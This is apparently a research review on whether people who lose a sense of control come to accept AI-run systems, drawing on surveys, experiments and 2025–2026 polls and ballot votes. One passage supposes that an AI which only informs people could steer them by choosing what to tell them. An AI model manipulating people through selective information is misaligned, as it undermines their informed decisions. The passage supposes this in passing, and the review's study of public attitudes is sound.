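Direct survey questions about machines have produced conflicting results. Novozhilova, Mays and Katz report the result most favourable to the idea of AI as a substitute in *Looking towards an automated future* (2024). In spring 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, they asked 1,150 Americans how comfortable they would be with AI managing a range of activities, from supermarkets to surgical teams. They defined AI agents as "smart computers that put into action decisions that they make by themselves", so the questions were about machines in charge rather than tools.

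People with a weaker internal locus of control, who felt less able to steer their own lives, were more comfortable with AI management in every area. Novozhilova and colleagues suggest that these people have less control to give up, which is a different explanation from compensatory control. Someone who thinks fate decides everything may not care whether a person or a machine runs the supermarket, and indifference is closer to acquiescence than to endorsement. Average comfort was below the middle of the five-point scale for all three groups of activities the researchers analysed: 2.8 for jobs that are easy to automate, such as customer service, 2.3 for jobs that are harder to automate, and 2.3 for personnel decisions such as firing. Some people who felt they had little control may therefore only have disliked AI management less than others did.

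Two details make the finding harder to interpret. Women and people on lower incomes were less comfortable with AI management, although poor people often feel that they have little control. The researchers also adjusted for how competent people felt with technology. People who felt competent were more comfortable with AI and probably also felt more in control of their lives, so the link between low control and comfort would probably be weaker without the adjustment.

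Later evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Cvetkovic (2025), in *Interactions With Smart Machines*, reports on four surveys of Finnish adults between 2021 and 2024, which began with 1,226 people and ended with 653. They covered attitudes to AI in 12 areas, including medicine, job recruitment and political decision-making. An internal locus of control was associated with more positive attitudes, but only in some areas. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, using an international sample of 543 people, also links an internal locus of control with a more optimistic view of AI.

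Experiments on power suggest the same. Ren and Hu (2026), in *Feeling powerful and less emotional*, asked 229 people in China to imagine being either a company's owner or an employee. Everyone then imagined going for a skin cancer screening and rated their preference from 1 (an AI doctor) to 8 (a human doctor). People who imagined being the owner averaged 4.9 and those who imagined being an employee averaged 5.9, a standardized difference of about 0.4, so feeling powerful made people more open to AI.

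That experiment could not show whether power had raised acceptance or powerlessness had lowered it, so Ren and Hu ran a second one, with 600 people, comparing a high-power group with a neutral one. The high-power group read text that addressed them with the respectful Chinese word for "you", and the neutral group read the ordinary form. The respectful wording raised ratings of an AI doctor from 6.1 to 6.6 on a nine-point scale but did not change ratings of a human doctor. However, it barely changed how powerful people felt (3.7 compared with 3.5), so they may just have liked the politeness.

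In a third experiment, with 365 people, those who imagined being owners were more willing to let an AI recommend a date than those who imagined being employees (6.0 compared with 5.1), but the two groups were equally willing to let an AI plan their investments. Ren and Hu conclude that powerful people rely less on their feelings, and that this matters most in choices that depend on feelings.

The American and Chinese results may both be right, because the two teams asked about different relationships with AI. The AI doctor and dating adviser work for the person, as a company owner's staff do, while the AI agents in the American survey manage things by themselves. People who feel in control could welcome a machine that serves them and object to one that takes charge. Novozhilova and colleagues cite an earlier study that fits this explanation, in which people with a strong internal locus of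 control were more uncomfortable with AI in powerful roles than with AI as a peer. But the studies also differ in country, year and method, and power over others differs from control over one's own life.

### Tracking people during the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers study a real loss of control. Wnuk, Oleksy and Maison (2020), in *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies*, surveyed 1,046 Poles in mid-March 2020, just after the government had closed schools and restaurants. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The coronavirus outbreak has made me feel less in control in my life". They also said whether the authorities should have the right to monitor citizens' movements with sensors and apps.

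People who felt they had lost more control were more supportive of monitoring. Each additional standard deviation of perceived loss of control went with 0.28 standard deviations more support, after Wnuk and colleagues adjusted for fear of infection. A week later, the researchers asked 1,680 people recruited through Facebook more detailed questions about measures such as cameras that use facial recognition to identify rule-breakers. This time the figure was only 0.06. Fear of infection predicted support better (0.22), and so did authoritarian attitudes once the researchers added them to the analysis (0.26).

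The link between lost control and support was stronger among people with authoritarian attitudes, who value obedience to authority. In the 2008 experiment on defending the political system, the people who turned to authority were also those already inclined to do so.

The surveys cannot show that losing control caused the support. A woman whose business has closed may feel helpless and also want any measure that might let her reopen it. She would then support tracking because she thinks it will work, not because rules and surveillance make the world seem less random. She would also be supporting the government that runs the app and the doctors who asked for it. The surveys are from the first weeks of the pandemic, so they also cannot show whether people would have accepted permanent surveillance.

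### Keeping the final say

People are more accepting of a system when researchers give them a say over a particular decision. Cvetkovic describes an experiment with 828 Finnish adults in which having control over an assistant at work increased trust in it, whether it was an AI or a human. By contrast, if giving up control to AI were reassuring, people should sometimes prefer a system that leaves them no choice.

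A larger set of experiments, published in 2023, found a similar pattern. In three preregistered studies, 1,192 people in the United Kingdom imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was choosing investments or a date for them. Some could ignore the choice, while others read that it would go ahead automatically. In all three studies, those who could ignore the choice were more willing to accept it. In the first investment study, they averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 for those who could not. For dating, the averages were 4.9 and 3.9.

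Whether a human or an algorithm made the choice had little effect. It made a reliable difference in only two of six comparisons, and both differences were small. So people seem to dislike losing control to a human expert about as much as to a machine. In one of the investment studies, participants rated the algorithm lower than the expert when they had no say (4.3 compared with 5.1), but not when they could overrule it. This pattern did not appear in the other two studies.

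Participants also cared about what they stood to gain. In the first investment study, increasing the predicted return from 2% to 20% raised acceptance of the decision from 4.7 to 5.3. People might therefore give up control to AI for practical reasons, without needing a substitute for that control, and may be happy with the arrangement only until they lose money.

None of these experiments measured how much control people felt over their lives in general. A person whose life feels chaotic could still want the final say over her own savings, or could be glad to let someone else decide. To test for substitution, researchers would have to lower people's general sense of control and then see whether they became more willing to give up the final say.

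### God and AI

Compensatory control theorists have studied God more than any other substitute, and an AI chatbot has a few similar qualities. It seems to know a great deal, it is always available, and it has no visible body. The research in Malaysia and Canada suggested that people can replace God with government, so perhaps they can also replace God with AI.

In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. Participants who had thought about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on matters from films to dental procedures. Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice.

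Even if this result were reliable, it would fit poorly with the idea of AI as a substitute. If God and AI met the same need for order, people who had just thought about a powerful God should have needed AI less. Karataş and Cutright's explanation does not involve making up for lost control.

The result may not be reliable anyway. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely replicated the five online experiments. In four of them, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. Moore and colleagues could not identify why the effect had disappeared, and did not repeat the other three experiments.

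In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright argue that the effect depends on whether participants followed the instructions and on how they already felt about AI. Either is possible. But an analysis that keeps only participants who thought about God as instructed may leave that group more religious than the comparison group. The two groups would then differ in more than what they had just been thinking about.

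Religious people seem more open to advice from AI. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies in 2025. More religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often, mainly because they tended to seek moral advice from many sources. They also saw AI as more of a moral authority, which explained a smaller part of the link. These believers seem to treat a chatbot as one more adviser alongside friends and family. If AI were replacing God, less religious people should have asked it for moral advice more often.

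One experiment fits substitution better. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction afterwards. AI could have this effect if it meets some of the needs that religion used to meet. Lost control is a less likely explanation, because a threat to control should have strengthened belief in God. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as less bound by the laws of nature than chemistry or medicine is. However, weaker faith does not mean that people had started to rely on AI instead.

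### Whether AI seems powerful, orderly and friendly

AI easily seems powerful enough to be a substitute, but its power can also frighten people. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports four studies with 1,897 people on conspiracy theories in which AI oppresses humanity, either on its own or as a tool of the authorities. Participants believed these theories more when the experiments described AI as more autonomous, and as less interdependent with people. In most cases this was partly because they saw AI as a greater threat to society. The researchers repeated one experiment in the United States and China and found the same effects.

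An AI that can act without human help is a more plausible source of order, but people are also more likely to suspect it of plotting against them. Gods and governments mostly don't have this problem. If the findings hold outside experiments, people should become more suspicious of AI as gradual disempowerment makes it more autonomous.

How orderly a system seems depends on what people can see of it. The efficient welfare system in the British experiment was highly orderly because it applied the same criteria to every application. The opaque version did too, but it kept its reasons secret, and critics suspected it of treating some groups more harshly. Showing claimants the rule might make the system seem more orderly, but they may also discover that the rule is unfair.

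The hardest condition to meet may be that people must see the system as on their side. *For Me or Against Me?* finds that the outcome of a decision affects how fair people think an AI decision-maker is compared with a human one. Someone whose benefits an AI has just cut is therefore unlikely to rely on it, even though she is the person whose control AI has most obviously reduced. Someone who lost control for another reason, such as an illness, could more easily see AI as on their side.

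Trust in political institutions could make people more accepting of AI. *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,806 people in six European countries through three surveys. People who generally trusted political institutions more, especially the European Union, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This suggests that people judge AI partly by the institutions around it, though it may also mean that some people are simply more trusting than others. If trust in AI depends on trust in government, people who have lost faith in government are unlikely to turn to AI as an alternative.

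### How small an effect through two links would be

Even if AI does lower perceived control, and low control does raise support for AI-run systems, the combined effect could be small. Suppose that AI lowers people's sense of control by *a* standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of lost control raises support by *b* standard deviations. If both links are causal and follow straight lines, the effect that passes through control is

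a × b.

For *a*, the British experiment gives 0.25 for an efficient AI system. For *b*, the first Polish survey gives 0.28 and the second gives 0.06. So the effect on support would be

0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07 or 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015

standard deviations. On the Polish question about monitoring citizens, 0.07 standard deviations is about 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. A randomly chosen person whose control AI had lowered would be more supportive than one it had not affected about 52 times in 100.

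A study comparing support in the two groups would need about 3,200 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.07, and about 70,000 in each for an effect of 0.015. None of the experiments on AI and control described here is nearly that large, so their failure to find such an effect would be weak evidence against it.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the two links come from different countries and involve different kinds of control. The Polish figures are correlations, so the causal effect could be zero, in which case AI could make people feel helpless without making them more supportive. But AI might eventually lower perceived control by far more than reading one description does. A drop of a full standard deviation would, by the same calculation, give an effect of between 0.06 and 0.28.

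A larger loss of control would probably also provoke more opposition. When British participants read that the state could no longer do without its AI, their sense of control fell by 0.89 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the higher Polish figure predicts a rise in support of about 0.25, but their trust in the government fell by about 0.36. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because trust in a government and support for tracking are different attitudes. But if losing control did make people more favourable towards the system, the other effects of that description must have made them less favourable by more than twice as much.

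## What the public says and does about AI in authority

Opinion surveys show how much support AI-run systems already have, though they can't isolate the effect of losing control as experiments can. In 2025 and 2026, many people trusted chatbots, but few wanted AI to make important decisions by itself.

### Trust in chatbots and in politicians

The result that seems most favourable to AI in authority comes from the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys covering about 70 countries. *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary by the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs the surveys, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* and Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) instead define the 58% as the share who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests,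 compared with 28% who trusted elected officials to do so.

The version with two separate ratings is probably right. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* compares chatbots with faith and community leaders the same way, by subtracting the percentage who trust one from the percentage who trust the other.

The difference matters because the share of people who trust chatbots more than officials can't be worked out from two separate percentages. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, between 30% and 58% trust chatbots but not officials. Some people who trust both, or distrust both, may also trust chatbots more, so the total share who trust chatbots more could be above or below 58%.

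Even so, twice as many people trusted a chatbot as trusted their politicians, and to make up for lost control, an outside system seems to need, among other things, to be on people's side. But a chatbot mostly helps the person using it, whereas an algorithm in a benefits office works for the government. Across the surveys, 55% of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies.

On a question closer to endorsement, about 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. That share rose slightly with each survey between March and August 2025. But someone who thinks their representative takes bribes might believe almost anything could decide better, without wanting AI to have the job.

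### Who should decide community matters

The ninth round of the Global Dialogues asked 1,103 people in 69 countries what role they wanted AI to have. Many felt they had little influence. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. In the setting that mattered most to them, 45.8% felt that their opinion counted only a little or not at all.

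Only 3.7% of respondents wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted a human to. Almost half (49.7%) wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. Some 48.7% of respondents thought their view would change nothing. Even if everyone who wanted AI to decide came from that group, they would make up only about 8% of it (3.7 ÷ 48.7), so these answers give little sign that feeling powerless makes people want an AI to take charge.

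About 77% of respondents also thought that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a community decision would mean for their household, would make them more likely to take part in the decision. Someone who had given up on having any influence would have little use for such a report, so the answers fit a wish to regain control better than a wish to hand it over. Compensatory control theory allows for this, because one of the four strategies it describes is strengthening one's own powers. But the result does not support the idea that people who feel powerless will want AI to govern them.

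Better performance might not change their minds. Asked to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of survey respondents still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Evidently, many people who think AI could outperform their politicians don't think this gives it the right to replace them.

However, a third of participants would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than attend a longer meeting in person. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, though fewer than 10% would let it attend a meeting in their place. People who hand over one tedious task after another could end up with little influence without ever having wanted AI to make decisions. Even an AI that only informs people can steer them by choosing what to tell them, so they might feel more in control while having less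 power.

The published results also do not compare people who felt powerless with people who did not. If, for example, 5% of the first group and 2% of the second wanted AI to decide, that would be a real difference even though both shares are tiny. It is also easier for people to say in a survey that they want to study the issues and decide for themselves than to spend an evening doing it.

The sample is also unusual. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Participants were mostly urban and comfortable with technology, and 67% were under 35, so they may like AI more than most people do. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), a survey report covering mostly rich democracies, 24% of people under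 30 expected none of six possible benefits or safeguards from government AI, compared with 41% of people aged 50 or over. The share of all adults who want AI to decide for them may therefore be lower than 3.7%.

### Keeping AI under human control

Polls with more representative samples also find little enthusiasm for AI in charge. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an American poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press helps to run. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar result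 from February, when 63% chose "too quickly".

These people want one outside system, the government, to restrain another, AI. They seem to have little faith that it will, since 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI and few thought either party would handle it better. Human control can also mean several things. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Someone worried about that might want AI kept under human control but not object to an algorithm that sets home-care hours.

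In a story that Fortune published, the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Theusch feels powerless and seems resigned to AI, which is closer to acquiescence than to endorsement. He is still worried about AI, and nothing he said suggests that he has come to think well of it.

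A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, suggests that such worry is common even among people who expect superhuman AI. Most Americans thought somebody would develop it. Yet nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove it safe. This is not strong evidence against rationalization, because people who expect superhuman AI may still hope to influence when and how it arrives.

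Many people use AI without wanting it in authority. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Of these, 72% had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved.

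Some of the growth in AI use is acquiescence, because 31% of employed people said their job required them to use it. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. An office worker could be angry about AI and still use a chatbot every day because her manager expects her to.

Anger does not have to lead to action, though. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had opposed. Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But AI ranked last among 13 issues they said they cared about. Politicians who do not act on AI may therefore lose few votes over it, even if most voters disagree with them.

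### Whether distrust of politicians leads to support for AI

If AI could replace a government that people had lost faith in, those who trusted the government least should be the most eager to let AI take over from politicians. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a survey that can test this. In November 2024, the researchers asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan how much they supported two uses of AI: helping members of parliament make better decisions, and making decisions in their place. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely), and the analysis covered 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan.

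Neither use was popular. Support for AI that helps politicians averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan, while support for "AI or robots" that make decisions in their place averaged 1.40 and 2.21. Nearly four in five people in the UK gave the lowest possible rating to replacing politicians, and almost half gave it to AI that only helps them. British people had viewed their government more favourably when they read about an efficient AI system for tax, welfare and bail, so they may object less to AI that carries out the rules than to AI that makes them.

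People who distrusted the government were not more willing to let AI replace politicians in either the UK or Japan. In the UK, trust made no reliable difference. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were slightly more willing, by 0.05 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale of trust. In both countries, people with more trust were also more supportive of AI that helps politicians.

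This counts against the idea that people treat AI as a substitute for government in the way that Canadians and Malaysians seemed to treat God. People who distrust the government may expect it to control the AI as well, but in that case AI does not offer them a separate source of order. Pickering and colleagues left out people who answered "don't know", and incomplete answers reduced their British sample from 1,322 to 990. People with no opinion about AI in parliament might be the most likely to go along with it.

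The OECD found a similar pattern in its 2025 survey. People who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. People with money worries were less optimistic than those without, and the share who were very positive was nine percentage points lower. People who felt they might face discrimination were also more sceptical. Poverty and discrimination often leave people with less control over their lives, so if losing control made people favour AI-run systems, we might expect these groups to be more favourable. But they also have more reason to fear that a government algorithm will treat them badly, and that fear could hide a smaller effect of low control.

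Acceptance of government AI seems to depend more on whether people think somebody is supervising it. People who expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about, on average, 0.75 more of the OECD's six outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment, than otherwise similar people who did not. This expectation was more strongly linked to optimism about AI than any other opinion about government. The link may exist because cheerful people gave favourable answers to both questions, but it also fits the Chinese robot experiments, in which people who felt threatened by machines wanted human hierarchies.

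### Acceptance in less democratic countries

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a Hungarian working paper, combined surveys of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with a democracy index. People in less democratic countries were more accepting of AI, considered it more trustworthy and trusted it more.

Much of the link between democracy and lower acceptance of AI reflects other differences between the countries. Each extra point on the democracy index went with 0.13 points less acceptance, but only 0.05 points less once Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for factors such as age, education, national income and knowledge of AI. By that estimate, two countries five points apart on the index would differ by about 0.2 points in acceptance. After the same adjustments, the link between democracy and trust in AI was no longer statistically reliable. The overall pattern still held when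 they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the recent boom in AI.

Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that system justification may be part of the reason. People who live under institutions that don't explain their decisions may come to defend those institutions, and then tolerate AI that gives no reasons. They also suggest that people might get used to unexplained decisions or learn to defer to authority.

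The study tests none of these explanations. It did not measure system justification or whether people would accept unexplained AI decisions. Someone may accept AI in a translation app and still object to it in a court. Country averages cannot show who within a country likes AI. In a dictatorship, for example, the strongest supporters of AI could be critics of the regime who hope software will be harder to bribe than officials. To test the role of system justification, researchers would need to ask the same people whether they think their political system is fair and whether they would accept an unexplained AI decision.

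### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They backed restrictions or bans in every contest but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while others, such as Granville, banned all data centres.

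Voters in nearly 40 towns rejected data center projects, and Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Citizens rather than elected officials introduced more than half of the measures. These votes were resistance, and they show that people can organize quickly against a powerful industry when they have a means of stopping it.

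However, a vote on data centres doesn't show what people think of AI-run systems. Opponents complained about rising electricity bills, water use, air pollution and noise, and data centres also support social media and streaming television. Someone who voted for a ban might be happy for an algorithm to process their benefit claim, while someone who dreads government by AI might have voted for the data centre because it would bring jobs and tax revenue.

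The dispute also involves control, since Mahoney writes that the opposition could advance an old demand of Black environmental activists for "a meaningful say" in whether polluting facilities get built in their communities. Theories of reactance and group-based control also predict resistance under the conditions in which the votes took place, because residents could see what they were opposing, could still prevent it, and could act with their neighbours.

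The towns were not typical, because campaigners are most likely to put a measure on the ballot where they expect to win. But opposition extends beyond them. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

AI in a government office is harder to fight this way. A town can refuse permission for a data centre, but benefit claimants rarely get to vote on the software that assesses them and may not know it exists. People who have defeated a data centre could therefore still put up with an AI-run benefits system.

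### Changes that a poll can miss

Few surveys measure both sense of control and attitudes to AI in the same people, and fewer follow those people over time. The Pew Research Center (2025) has asked Americans whether they feel in control of AI in their own lives, but a person can feel unable to avoid chatbots and still feel in control of everything else. The Finnish surveys that Cvetkovic analysed measured both locus of control and attitudes to AI, but the results do not show whether people change their minds about AI after losing control.

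Repeated polls of different people can even hide a large change. In the Rutgers project, 46% of Americans in August 2026 were confident that AI would act in the public interest, almost the same as in late 2024. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, possibly because the presidency passed to a Republican between the two surveys and people trust AI more when their own side is in power. The total could also stay steady if some people came to support AI after losing control and enough others turned against it.
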